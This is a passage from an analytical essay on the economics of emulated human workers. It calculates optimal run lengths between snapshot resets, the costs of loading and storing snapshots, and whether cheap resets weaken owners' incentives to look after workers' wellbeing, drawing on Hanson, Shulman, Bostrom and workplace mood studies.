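Sleep restores alertness, but it also helps memory. People generally remember new material better after a night's sleep than after the same number of hours awake. On the standard account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records the day's events and then replays parts of them during sleep, and connections in the cortex gradually change until they can store the memories long term. Some researchers also think that synapses across the brain strengthen during the day and that sleep weakens them again, which would make room for more learning, but others dispute this.

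A faithful emulation would need sleep for the same reasons as a person. If an engineer removed only an emulated accountant's sleepiness, the accountant might stay awake but learn less and less.

None of this matters much to a copy who will end tonight. She can still form new memories during the day, so at four o'clock she knows what the client wrote to her at ten. Nobody will ask her about it next month, so the memory doesn't need to last. A worker who never sleeps is suited to tax returns, phone calls and other work that fits into one day, but not to spending a month learning a new tax code, because each day's material builds on what she has kept from the days before.

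The template therefore has to sleep during training, but this adds little to the cost of each copy because all of them benefit. It is less clear how many nights of sleep she needs before the owner saves her. In *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*, young adults who had been short of sleep recovered fully within one or two eight-hour nights. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an older experiment in which one recovery sleep was not enough after a week of five-hour nights. A cautious owner could give the template a week off. At $3 an hour, that costs $504, or about five cents for each of ten thousand copies.

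Resetting is difficult to use in jobs where each day's work is also training, such as running a research project or looking after one client for years. The worker has to sleep because she needs to remember what she has learned, and the owner has to pay for the time she spends asleep. Short-lived copies could still do some of her smaller tasks.

### The two estimates against the evidence

The table compares fresh copies, who work every hour they run, with an emulation on various schedules. An ordinary hour is an hour of work in a week of moderate length. The figures don't account for the reset.

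| Schedule of the worker who is never reset | Hours run per week | Ordinary hours of work done | Gain from fresh copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 40 hours, runs all week | 168 | 40 | 4.2 |
| Works 63 hours, runs all week | 168 | 56 | 3.0 |
| Works 63 hours, runs only to work and sleep | 119 | 56 | 2.1 |
| Works 84 hours, runs all week, never slows down | 168 | 84 | 2.0 |

Hanson's factor of two or three holds up well for work that fits into a day. It comes mostly from hours not worked, and it assumes little more than that emulations have to sleep and that running one for an hour costs as much when it sleeps as when it works. The exact figure depends on how much waking time off emulations need. We can't work that out from the factory records, because munitions workers also spent their time off on housework and travel. The last row uses Hanson's guess of 12 hours a day with no days off. Munitions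 workers would have slowed down on that schedule, but an accountant, who does no heavy physical work, perhaps wouldn't.

Shulman's "severalfold" is right if several can mean about three. Most of the gain doesn't depend on keeping tasks under an hour, because a copy who works for twelve hours and then ends skips as much sleep as twelve copies who work for one hour each. This matters a great deal for how long an owner should run each copy. The extra benefit of hourly resets comes from keeping workers at their peak and, judging by the human data, is somewhere between nothing and about 25 per cent.

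Shulman could fairly reply that these data are averages, and that he proposes saving a worker at her very best moment. On a good morning, Ruth might finish three tax returns in the time one usually takes. Part of that will be luck, such as a tidy client or a quiet phone, which a snapshot doesn't preserve. Her owner could find out how much is luck by starting a hundred copies from that morning and giving each a different return. Nobody can do this with humans, so the effect of starting from a worker's best state hasn't been measured. It is probably modest for tax returns, but it could be very large in a field like mathematics, where a person may go months between good ideas, if the state she was in helped her have one.

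## How long an instance should run before it is reset

An owner who starts Ruth from a rested snapshot still has to decide when to end her. As she tires, she does less work per hour. But resetting her takes time, because the machine has to load the snapshot and the new Ruth may need a briefing before she can do anything useful. If resets took no time, the owner would replace her as soon as she slowed down. Because they do, the best run length is longer, and the owner can find it with a little calculus.

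### The rule

Let *p*(*t*) be Ruth's rate of output after *t* hours of work, with a fresh hour counting as 1. Let *c* be the reset cost, which is everything the owner spends or forgoes in replacing her, counted in hours of running cost. All the hours are subjective. If every instance runs for *T* hours, the owner pays for *T* + *c* hours and gets the work Ruth did in *T* of them. The average output per hour paid for is

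*A*(*T*) = [∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) d*t*] / (*T* + *c*)

This is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens when *p*(*T*) × (*T* + *c*) equals the integral. Dividing both sides by *T* + *c* gives

*p*(*T*) = *A*(*T*)

So the owner should end Ruth when her current rate of output has dropped to the average for the whole cycle, including the reset. This works like school grades, where a new mark raises a pupil's average if it is above that average and lowers it if it is below. The owner should keep Ruth as long as her next few minutes will be better than average, even if she is well past her best.

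The rule works only if her rate of output is falling at that point. If she takes an hour to warm up, her rate will also equal the average once on the way up, and that would be the worst time to end her.

### A worked example

Suppose Ruth loses 5 per cent of a fresh hour's output with every hour she works, so *p*(*t*) = 1 − 0.05*t*. After four hours she works at 80 per cent of her fresh rate, and after twenty she gets nothing done. Over a run of *T* hours she produces *T* − 0.025*T*². The rule then gives

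1 − 0.05*T* = (*T* − 0.025*T*²) / (*T* + *c*)

which simplifies to *T*² + 2*cT* − 40*c* = 0, so

*T* = −*c* + √(*c*² + 40*c*)

By comparison, a maintained Ruth on the same curve works for 12 hours and then has 12 hours off at full running cost. She produces 8.4 hours' worth of work in 24 hours, an average of 0.35 per hour.

| Reset cost *c* | Best run | Average output | Compared with the maintained Ruth |
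|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 hours (36 seconds) | 0.62 hours | 0.97 | 2.8 times |
| 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | 1.9 hours | 0.90 | 2.6 times |
| 1 hour | 5.4 hours | 0.73 | 2.1 times |

These figures illustrate the rule and are not estimates. The 5 per cent is a round number, though a similar figure appears in *The Age of Em*. A review on the blog Slate Star Codex quotes the book's figure for the loss from mental fatigue as about 0.1 per cent a minute, or 6 per cent an hour. The decline over a normal day appears slower in the factory and call-centre records.

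The best run length grows slowly as resets take longer. Raising the reset time a hundredfold, from 36 seconds to an hour, makes the best run only about nine times longer. The owner also loses very little by getting the run length slightly wrong, so Ruth can finish a tax return before she is reset. With a six-minute reset, the best possible average is 0.905, while a one-hour run gives 0.886 and a four-hour run gives 0.878.

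Shulman expects his method to work best on tasks that take under an hour, and Hanson thinks many spur tasks would take about an hour. On this curve, an hour is the best run length only if a reset takes about 95 seconds. If it takes six minutes, the owner does better by giving the same instance of Ruth two one-hour tasks in a row.

The formula also applies to rest. For an owner who cares only about output, a night's sleep is another way to get a fresh Ruth, and *c* is the time it takes. Setting *c* to 12 hours gives a best working day of 13 hours and an average output of 0.35, so the 12-hour day was already about right. If Ruth needs only eight hours of sleep and her owner pauses her for the rest of her time off, the best working day is 11.6 hours and the average output is 0.42. On this curve, a reset beats rest whenever it takes less time, and loading a file should take much less than eight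 hours.

### Why the shape of the curve matters

Real tiredness probably doesn't follow a straight line. In the Dutch call centre, calls answered rose by 0.9 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in hours. If Ruth's output over a run follows the same pattern, it is proportional to *T*^0.9, and the rule gives *T* = 9*c*, so the best run length is directly proportional to the reset time. With a six-minute reset she should run for 54 minutes, and with a one-hour reset for nine hours. However, the pattern comes from ordinary part-time shifts, and it can't hold for very short runs because it implies that she works infinitely fast at the start.

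The experiments on vigilance suggest a very different pattern, with almost no decline for about sixteen hours and a steep decline after that. If Ruth worked at her full rate for sixteen hours and then faded quickly, her average output over those hours and a six-minute reset would be 16/16.1, or 0.994, of her full rate. The owner would keep her running until her output dropped below that average, so the run would last about sixteen hours. It would last about as long if the reset took one minute or thirty.

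With the same six-minute reset, Ruth should run for 54 minutes, 1.9 hours or 16 hours, depending on how she tires. We can't tell from the human data which figure is closest for an emulated accountant. Her owner could find out easily enough by recording how much work a batch of identical copies finishes each hour.

Mistakes that destroy a lot of work also shorten the best run. Suppose Ruth makes one serious mistake per thousand hours when fresh, the rate rises steadily to two per thousand after twelve hours, and each mistake destroys 500 hours' worth of work. Subtracting the expected losses from the original straight line gives *p*(*t*) = 0.5 − 0.092*t*. With a six-minute reset, the best run falls from 1.9 hours to about 0.95.

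### Loading the state

A reset first requires loading Ruth's saved state back into the machine. How long that takes depends on the size of the state, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap ranged from 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits. The low end is about 0.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and the high end is more than a trillion petabytes.

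Between those extremes, the roadmap estimated that a network of simple spiking neurons would need 8 petabytes, and a model of the electrical activity in each part of each neuron would need 10. Also tracking the chemicals in each part would raise that to about 1,000 petabytes. For comparison, El Capitan, one of the world's largest supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a human emulation with moderately detailed neurons would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which xAI built to train language models. But that emulation couldn't form new memories, so a useful Ruth would need a more capable cluster.

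Results were similar for a simulation with about as many neurons as a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion model neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The full model needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2.65 petabytes of memory. Instead of storing synapses, their program can regenerate each one from a short random seed whenever a signal reaches it. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth.

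Ruth's owner couldn't use this trick, which works for synapses that never change and came from a random-number generator. Ruth's synapses hold her childhood memories and her knowledge of the tax code, which no short seed would reproduce, so her owner would have to store each synapse individually. At ten bytes each, 100 trillion synapses take up a petabyte, a reasonable round number for an example.

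A machine that reads a terabyte per second loads a petabyte in 1,000 seconds, or 0.28 subjective hours if Ruth runs at human speed. On the straight-line curve, her best run would then last about 3.1 hours, and her average output would be 0.85.

Hanson, however, expects a typical emulation to run a thousand times faster than a human. A faster Ruth needs more computing but about the same memory, as Grace explains, so a reset still has to load a petabyte. If that still takes 1,000 seconds, the machine stands idle for 278 subjective hours. Eight subjective hours of sleep would take only 29 seconds, so an owner with that machine should let Ruth sleep rather than reset her.

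The result is very different if bandwidth grows along with speed. The most likely way to run Ruth a thousand times faster is to divide her brain among many more processors, each with its own memory and its own connection to the others. Each processor then loads a smaller share of her, and all of them can load at once. Each node in Shenzhen can take in about 200 gigabytes a second, so 4,608 of them could in principle receive a petabyte in 1.1 seconds if something could send it that fast. Another machine with the same snapshot in memory might be able to. At a thousand times human speed, 1.1 seconds is only 0.3 subjective hours.

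Hanson's assumption that running cost is proportional to speed is consistent with this, since a thousand times the hardware budget should buy many extra connections. But in existing hardware, Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has tripled every two years, while the bandwidth between chips has grown only 1.4-fold in the same interval. At those rates, processing power grows 243-fold in ten years and bandwidth about 5-fold. If owners used all the extra processing power to run Ruth faster on the same number of chips, a reload would take about 45 times as many subjective hours at the end of the decade as at the start.

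An owner could reduce the time lost to reloading by leaving unchanged data in place, since the machine already contains a Ruth who differs from the snapshot by only a few hours' experience. In the roadmap's spiking model, half of the eight bytes per synapse record which neuron it connects to, and few connections change in a day, so most of that half could stay. An owner could also fit extra memory and load the next Ruth while the present one is still working, so that the processors hardly stop. But memory is already one of the main bottlenecks for simulations of this size, and doubling it could cost more than the idle time.

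Idle hardware also costs less than busy hardware. Hanson expects energy and cooling to make up about half of an emulation's running cost, and a machine waiting for data should use much less of both. If it used no energy or cooling while idle, 1,000 idle seconds at human speed would cost as much as 0.14 hours of running, and the best run length would be about 2.2 hours instead of 3.1.

### Storing the snapshots

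Storing a snapshot is a separate cost from loading it, and for resets alone it is tiny. Hard disks have sold for roughly $15 to $30 a terabyte in recent years. At $20 a terabyte, a petabyte of disk costs $20,000, or about 46 cents an hour over five years, excluding electricity and backups. If ten thousand instances start from the same snapshot, each one's share is negligible.

Hanson's claim that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes is plausible on price. Saving Ruth that often would produce twelve copies an hour, and the twelve petabytes of disk to hold them cost $240,000. That price is for today's disks, so it should be compared with the price of computing today, not with the invented running cost of $3 an hour, which assumes future computers. The 86-billion-neuron simulation by Lu and colleagues took 0.9 to 1.7 million processor-hours for each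 hour of brain time. At a dollar per processor-hour, that is $0.9 to $1.7 million, so twelve full copies would add between 14 and 27 per cent. The proportion stays the same if storage and computing get cheaper at similar rates, which is roughly what the 2008 roadmap expected.

Bandwidth is a bigger problem for frequent archiving. Saving a petabyte every five subjective minutes takes 3.3 terabytes a second at human speed, and a thousand times that at the speed of Hanson's typical emulation. At one terabyte a second, each save would take almost 17 minutes, so the next would be due long before it finished. Frequent archiving therefore probably means saving only what has changed since the last copy.

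Shulman's method needs frequent saves at first, because the owner has to find the moment when Ruth was at her best. Saving her every five minutes over a 12-hour day produces 144 snapshots. After testing them and picking one, the owner can delete the other 143 and reuse the disks for somebody else.

### Briefings and notes

For many jobs, telling the new Ruth what she needs to know would take longer than loading her. If every copy has to read the client's 400 pages of records, each run starts with two hours of no output, and she begins the return at 90 per cent of her fresh rate. With six minutes for loading, 2.1 hours are lost at each reset. Average output is highest if each copy then works for another 6.8 hours, but it is still only 0.56 of the fresh rate.

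If the owner follows Shulman and starts twenty runs from a snapshot of one instance who has read the records, each run's share of the reading is six minutes, and the time lost to each reset falls to 0.2 hours. The best run length is then 2.5 hours, and the average output is 0.78. The snapshot removes nearly all of the briefing time per run, but each copy still starts with two hours of fatigue.

Letting the reader sleep for eight hours before saving her would fix that. With twenty runs, the sleep adds 24 minutes to each reset, and average output barely changes, at a little over 0.78. With two hundred runs, the sleep raises average output from 0.81 to 0.88. On this curve, a rested snapshot starts to raise average output at about twenty runs, and an owner with only three runs would get more output by starting them tired.

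Some jobs take longer than one run, so Ruth has to hand her work on to a copy who remembers none of it. Suppose she is dealing with a tax dispute, and each day's notes take the next copy five minutes to read. This is trivial on the second morning, but after 96 days there are eight hours of notes, and reading them takes as long as the night's sleep that would have let Ruth remember the work herself. The owner could postpone that point by having somebody summarise the notes, or by starting from a newer snapshot of a Ruth who had read them all and slept. But if only one Ruth works on the dispute, no other copies benefit from that snapshot, and the owner might as well have let her sleep each night.

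### When lost learning favours a longer run

A reset also erases whatever Ruth has learnt about doing her job better. How much the owner loses depends on who else could use the knowledge.

Suppose the maintained Ruth gets 1 per cent better every working day. She starts at an average of 0.35, while copies of the original snapshot, reset in six minutes, stay at 0.90. She matches their average after about 96 working days and their total output after about 169. By day 169 she would have to be more than five times as productive as when she started, which seems unlikely for an accountant who was already good. If her improvement levelled off at 50 per cent, she would reach only 0.53 and never catch up.

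Even if Ruth did get better, her owner could save her on day 96 and start two hundred copies of that version. General skill is therefore a reason to run one instance for a long time and copy her, which is why Hanson expects training to get cheaper. He adds that owners would want trainees to vary a lot in productivity and workers to vary little. That makes sense if the owner tries many trainees and copies only the best.

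Lost learning makes longer runs better for the workers themselves in two situations. In the first, Ruth's output rises during a run because of what she learnt earlier in that run. A novelist who needs three hours to get back into her book effectively loses at least three hours with each reset. If loading takes another six minutes, her best run on the straight-line curve is about eight and a half hours, with an average output of 0.58. She can still do better with resets than by taking twelve hours off, provided that each day's chapter doesn't depend on memories of the last.

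In the second case, every worker learns something different. If two hundred Ruths each look after a different family, each needs her own snapshot. An instance who was reset instead of sleeping would have to relearn everything the family had told her since the last save. If that takes longer than eight hours, letting her sleep saves time. People also tend not to write down some of what she would need to relearn, such as that the daughter's divorce is a sore subject.

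### The same problem in machines and other software

Economists and engineers have studied this kind of problem since the 1920s, mostly to decide when to replace machines. A delivery van costs more to keep on the road each year. The standard advice is to sell it when keeping it another year would cost more than the average yearly cost of a new van, including its purchase price. Ruth's reset cost takes the place of the purchase price, and her tiredness that of the repair bills. Ecologists use the same equation for a bird that leaves a bush once it finds food there no faster than its overall average, counting the time it spends flying between bushes.

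The simplest version of replacement theory assumes that every replacement is identical to the original when new. Instances started from one snapshot would meet this assumption, though vans never quite do. When a better replacement becomes available, the owner should compare the present worker's current output with the replacement's average output. Suppose a new template is 4 per cent more productive than Ruth at every stage of tiredness. With a six-minute reset, copies of this template would average 0.94. Ruth's output falls to that level after 1.2 hours, so her owner should end her at that point, instead of after 1.9 hours as before.

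Hanson expects templates to wear out too, because brains become less flexible as they adapt to experience. Within a few subjective centuries, he expects, an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. The owner would then face the same choice on a much longer timescale, and a reset would require years of training.

Replacement theory also shows when early replacement is pointless. If a part is as likely to fail in its first week as in its tenth year, swapping it on a schedule achieves nothing. Likewise, if Ruth's mistakes come from carelessness that is as common at nine in the morning as at six in the evening, resetting her won't prevent them.

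The operators of large computers face a similar choice when a long calculation might crash. They save the program's progress from time to time, which they call checkpointing. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means losing more work in a crash. In 1974, John Young worked out that the best interval is approximately

√(2 × time to save × average time between crashes)

With a six-minute save and a crash every twenty hours on average, this gives two hours between saves. The exact formula for Ruth gave a similar 1.9 hours for a six-minute reset, because fatigue and random crashes cause nearly the same expected loss. A program with a 1 in 20 chance of crashing each hour loses half an interval's work on average when it crashes, so its expected loss over *T* hours is about *T*²/40 hours of work. A worker whose output falls by 5 per cent of its starting level each hour also loses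 *T*²/40 over a run.

Someone restoring a crashed program wants the newest saved state, to lose as little as possible, but Ruth's owner deliberately goes back to an older one to remove the last few hours, which made her tired. An owner who runs her for only two hours hardly needs checkpoints, since a crash can destroy at most two hours' work and the morning's snapshot is already saved.

Software rejuvenation, the practice of restarting a program on purpose before it fails, is the closest match to resetting an emulated worker. Engineers at AT&T named the practice in the 1990s. It is used for programs that get worse the longer they run, because they fail to release memory they have finished with or because small errors pile up.

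The best-known case is the American Patriot missile battery in the 1991 Gulf War. A rounding error in how it converted clock time grew the longer the system ran, so its radar looked for incoming missiles in slightly the wrong place. Israeli users found that after eight hours the shift was 20 per cent of the region the radar was searching, according to a 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office. At 50 per cent, which it would reach after about twenty hours, the battery could no longer track a Scud missile. Restarting the system took a minute or two and set the clock back to zero.

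The army warned its crews against "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been on for more than a hundred hours failed to track a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Because a restart would have done so little harm compared with a miss, even a very rough estimate of the right run length would have been enough.

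Engineers sometimes restart a program when its memory use looks abnormal, rather than at a fixed time. Ruth's owner could likewise monitor her output and reset her when it drops too far. Suppose a client shouts at her forty minutes into a run, and her output drops from 0.97 to 0.85, below the 0.90 that a fresh copy would average. A twenty-minute break might settle her, but a reset takes six minutes.

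## Whether cheap resets remove the reason to look after a worker

An owner who cares only about output will choose a six-minute reset over a twenty-minute break. Cheap resets might then seem to leave owners no reason to look after their workers at all. The argument goes like this:

1. An owner who only wants profit values a worker's condition only for its effect on her output.
2. A reset restores that output.
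3. Neglecting her can therefore never cost more than a reset.
4. Resets will become nearly free.
5. Looking after her will therefore not be worth paying for.

The argument that cheap resets remove the reason to look after a worker is mostly right about a copy doing a short task that nobody needs her to remember. It is wrong about workers who know things that would take a long time to relearn, and it overlooks the template, whose condition every copy inherits. But the owner's remaining reasons for care are mostly about protecting output, and they protect a worker's welfare only when output depends on it.

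### How much care an owner would buy

Let *L* be the output Ruth will lose if nobody helps her, *c* the reset cost, and *K* the cost of replacing any useful knowledge that a reset would erase. All three are in hours, and an hour of Ruth's work counts as worth about what an hour of running her costs, as it roughly would be in a competitive market. An owner who does nothing for Ruth can either put up with her lower output or reset her, and will choose whichever is cheaper. Care that costs *m* is therefore worth buying only if

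*m* < the smaller of *L* and (*c* + *K*)

Suppose an argument with a client leaves Ruth so distressed that she would work at 80 per cent of her usual rate for the next 40 hours, losing 8 hours' worth of work. An hour's rest would cure her. If her owner had no way to reset her, letting her rest would save a net seven hours of work. But if a reset takes six minutes and her memory holds nothing worth keeping, the owner will give up at most 0.1 hours to cure her, so Ruth doesn't get her rest. If she has learnt things about the client that a new copy would need five hours to relearn, the limit rises to 5.1 hours and the owner lets her rest.

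Short runs reduce spending on care even when nobody is considering an early reset. If Ruth's run ends in two hours anyway, her distress can reduce her output by at most 0.4 hours' worth of work, so an hour's rest would lose more work than it saved.

The limit is never quite zero, though, so an owner would still buy care that costs less than a reset, such as a three-minute break that settles Ruth. Pleasant surroundings would also be worth providing, since they take up no running time and virtual scenery is cheap. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, imagines emulations working in mountain palaces or beside a lagoon, free of noise, draughts and insects. But Hanson notes that it would usually be far too expensive to fill a virtual world with intelligent characters, since each of them needs about as much computing as a worker. A lunch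 companion for Ruth, for example, would cost another $3 an hour.

In the *Superintelligence 18* thread, Hanson argued that even poor emulations could live in what we would consider luxury. Another commenter replied that emulations who cared about comfort would lose out to those who were indifferent to it and thought only about their work. Hanson answered that the surroundings would have to be undistracting, but that luxurious surroundings can meet that requirement. He seems right, because this kind of comfort takes so few resources to provide. But it would do little for Ruth if she needs an hour off.

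### When neglect costs more than a reset

A reset undoes Ruth's distress but not the work she did while distressed. Suppose distress slows her by 20 per cent and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of a mistake that destroys 500 hours of work. If her owner takes an hour to notice, she loses 0.2 hours of work to slowness and an expected 0.5 hours to mistakes. The six-minute reset brings the total to 0.8 hours, eight times the loss from the reset alone. Most of that loss has already happened by the time the owner notices, so it is a reason to prevent distress but not to treat it.

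A reset also leaves the cause of the distress in place. If a queue of abusive callers upsets every Ruth within half an hour, her owner can keep resetting her, but resets then take six minutes in every 36, or a sixth of the machine's time. With ordinary tiredness and runs of about two hours, they would take only a twentieth. An owner with two hundred instances therefore loses about 23 more hours of running time for every hour they all work. A filter that blocked the worst callers could take a thousand hours to write and still make up that time within two subjective days. Resetting one upset copy takes only six minutes, but a bad job can upset thousands of copies, which makes the job worth improving.

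Better computers won't make every reset nearly free either. Faster loading reduces *c*, but relearning takes a new Ruth the same number of subjective hours on any machine. To reduce *K*, the owner has to get the knowledge out of Ruth's head, for example by asking her to write everything down. As her notes grow, she becomes easier to replace and her owner has less reason to look after her.

### What happiness does to output

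The 20 per cent drop in Ruth's output is invented, but researchers have measured how mood affects human work. In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) ran three kinds of experiment in which they made randomly chosen people happier and paid participants for each piece of work they finished. In the main experiment, participants watched either a ten-minute comedy clip or a neutral one before doing long additions. In another, they got fruit, chocolate and drinks. The happier participants got about 12 per cent more done. The experiments had over 700 participants in total, according to a briefing from the SMF, a British think tank. Oswald and colleagues also found that people who had experienced a bereavement or a family illness were less happy and less productive, though that comparison could not be randomised.

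Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, looked for the same effect in a real job. For six months, they emailed 1,793 sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres weekly to ask how happy they had felt that week. Selling more might itself make workers happier, so the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of happiness on sales. Gloomy weather lowered workers' moods in buildings with plenty of windows but had no clear effect in buildings with almost none. The company sent calls from all over the country to whichever worker was free, so the local weather should not have changed who was calling.

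On this method, one extra point of happiness on a scale of 0 to 10 raised weekly sales by about 12 per cent, or three sales on top of 25. Almost all the gain came from turning more calls into sales. The effect was negligible when workers only took routine orders. For complex tasks such as negotiating, it was close to 20 per cent, according to *How we feel matters at work* (2023), a summary from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, which one of the researchers directs.

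The true effect may be much smaller. In an earlier version of the paper, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020) compared people's happiest weeks with their unhappiest, and sales differed by only about 13 per cent across the whole scale. The weather-based method gives nearly that much for a single point out of ten. The researchers think the simpler comparison understates the effect, because a one-question survey measures mood imprecisely and because busy weeks bring in more sales but make people less happy. That is plausible, but the weather-based estimate is also imprecise. In the 2020 version, the estimated increase in sales from one step on a five-point scale was about 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 45 per cent.

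By contrast, a study of American call centres found that better moods lowered productivity. Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity*, followed 2,720 workers at nine centres belonging to one retailer, and used rain and the results of local sports teams as sources of good and bad moods. Workers could rate their mood on a five-step scale from "frustrated" to "unstoppable". A one-step improvement reduced the calls they answered by about 1.1 an hour, or 15 per cent of the average. They spent more time off the phone, but their calls were no longer and their customers no more satisfied.

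The drop was largest among workers on fixed pay, while good moods seemed to help those who earned mostly commission. About 70 per cent of the British workers received a large performance bonus, which Coviello and colleagues think could explain why the two results differ. They also found some evidence that a bad mood makes people expect the worst, which might keep an employee on a fixed wage at her desk. In their data, workers reported their mood on only about 15 per cent of working days. According to *Happiness and productivity* (2025), a review of the wider research, happier workers are generally more productive, but the link varies by occupation and there is little evidence that happiness is the cause.

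It is hard to tell which group of workers Ruth would resemble. A copy who ends tonight can't spend a bonus, so she may be more like the American workers on fixed pay. Her owner could instead pay the bonus to somebody she cares about, such as the template or her other copies.

Mood therefore probably affects output within a run, in one direction or the other, so an owner who wants only profit has a reason to care about it. But the reason is weak for any one copy, because a 12 per cent gain over a two-hour run is about 14 minutes of work. If Ruth is gloomy, her owner could spend up to 14 minutes cheering her up, or six minutes replacing her with a copy who was cheerful when saved.

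### Looking after the template

Every copy of Ruth starts in the condition she was in when her owner saved her. Her owner could show her the comedy clip once and save her while she was still amused, and each copy would begin work in a good mood. Nobody knows whether the mood would last for two hours, but trying this would take only ten minutes of running time, which costs almost nothing when divided among a million copies.

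The same arithmetic applies to more serious care. If a treatment raises output by *g* in every hour the copies work, and the owner runs *N* copies for *T* hours each, the owner should be willing to spend up to

*g* × *N* × *T*

A 1 per cent gain over a million two-hour runs equals 20,000 hours of work. To get it, an owner could spend more than two subjective years of running time on the template's health, sleep and state of mind and still break even. An hour's rest that produced the same gain would make up the lost time after 50 runs.

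Resets shift an owner's spending on care from the instance to the template, and the more copies the owner runs, the more it is worth spending on the template. No employer of humans has so strong an incentive, because treating one accountant well improves only one accountant's work. The argument that cheap resets make care worthless therefore leaves out a large part of the owner's spending.

The owner, however, is paying for the template's condition when the snapshot is saved. If Ruth has a breakdown that afternoon, the snapshot and the copies that start from it are unaffected. Her owner still needs her if she is training for the next snapshot. If no next snapshot is planned, or if copies of somebody else have taken over the work, the reason to look after her is gone.

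Owners could also apply Shulman's trial-and-error training to the template's condition, by giving each of a hundred copies a different week of work, rest or treatment and saving only the best one as the new template. The hundred weeks would take 16,800 hours, which the same 1 per cent gain would make up for. Some copies would have a lovely week, and others would have a terrible one because the owner wanted to know whether it would help.

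### Whether the most productive mood is a happy one

The purpose of all this spending is to produce whatever state of mind gets the most work done, which need not be a happy one. Bostrom expects the digital equivalents of drugs and neurosurgery to make an emulation's mood easy to adjust. If so, we would be wrong to guess how emulated workers would feel by imagining ourselves in their place, because their owners would choose whatever feelings were most profitable.

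That takes more skill at altering brains than Hanson assumes, but an owner could also choose a mood without editing the brain. Ruth has cheerful mornings and anxious ones. Her owner could save her on one of each, start a hundred copies from each snapshot, and keep whichever set did more work.

There is some reason to expect cheerful copies to outcompete others. Bostrom cites surveys in which people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness helped our ancestors get by, it might help emulations too. He finds this argument weak, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit software doing office work. People may also have evolved to be cheerful partly because seeming healthy and well liked attracts friends, in which case they would be more cheerful than their work requires. Joyful workers might also be prone to flights of fancy that most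 employers don't want, so the best worker could be a sullen or anxious one who thinks only about avoiding mistakes.

Bostrom presents these scenarios only as possibilities we don't know to be false. In the bad one, he imagines a worker straining on a steep treadmill who will die at her next break, in 49 years. In the good one, joyful eagerness is the most productive state for most jobs, and life as an emulation is close to paradise.

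The call-centre studies provide a little evidence on this. Good moods helped people who had to persuade customers, made almost no difference to routine orders, and reduced the number of calls handled by workers on fixed pay. If emulations followed the same pattern, an owner might want sales staff to be in good moods and clerks to be in bad ones. But both studies measured ordinary moods, not anything like Bostrom's treadmill. The finding about bereavement suggests that severe unhappiness reduces output, so owners would probably avoid workers in despair, but they would have much less reason to avoid workers who were only worried all day.

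Resets make unhappy moods more attractive to an owner than to an employer of humans. A manager who keeps people frightened may get more work out of them for a while, but loses work later when they fall ill or resign. Suppose fear raises Ruth's output by 10 per cent for three hours and then leaves her useless for a week. An employer who couldn't reset her wouldn't want that, but an owner who reset her every two hours would get the extra 10 per cent in every run and never reach the bad week. Hanson expects strong competition among emulations to bring more punishment at work, which might be one way to produce the fear.

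Resets also weaken the argument from human evolution, because a copy's mood has to stay useful only until her owner resets her, rather than for years, as our ancestors' moods did.

### Owners who want more than profit

Some owners would care about Ruth for her own sake. If a family firm would give up two hours of running time to spare her the 40 hours of distress, the most it will spend on her rises from 0.1 to 2.1 hours, so she gets her hour's rest. If she rests once every 40 hours of work, the firm's costs are a little over 2 per cent higher than if it reset her each time. The firm could easily afford this in Hanson's economy, where pay may be up to four times the cost of hardware, but in Shulman's perfectly competitive market, where pay only just covers running cost, a less considerate rival would take its clients.

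Ruth might also own herself. This could be common, since Hanson thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from owning emulations. Unlike an outside owner, she feels her own distress, and she would pay something to end it even if her work didn't suffer. But running her machine costs her as much as it would cost an outside owner. If she sees a reset as choosing not to remember a bad afternoon, which is how Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur, she will often choose it because it is cheap. She will pay for rest as long as she can afford it if she thinks a reset would kill her, which makes her more expensive to hire than a self-employed accountant who doesn't mind being reset.

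Being able to leave gives human workers some protection, but when one copy of Ruth walks out, her owner loses only six minutes and whatever she was working on. However, her copies are so alike that conditions bad enough to make one rested Ruth refuse to work will probably make nearly all of them refuse, and a reset will only produce another refusal. The owner therefore has to offer conditions that a fresh Ruth will accept for the length of a run. This is a low standard, and the owner can lower it further by switching to a template who tolerates more.

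Copies would have more power if they bargained together. Hanson calls all the copies of one original person a clan, and he expects clans to negotiate over work as a unit. If Ruth's whole clan withdrew from a firm, the firm would lose its template and what it had spent on training her. Competition limits this threat, since Hanson expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages, and several of them could presumably do accounts. A clan's negotiators might also care more about its total income than about how any one copy feels.

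### Charging owners for deletion

A government could give owners more reason to look after workers by charging for each deletion. With a charge of *d* hours' running cost, the most an owner will spend on care becomes the smaller of *L* and (*c* + *K* + *d*). In the example of the angry client, a charge of one hour, or $3, raises the limit from 0.1 hours to 1.1, which is just enough for Ruth to get her rest.

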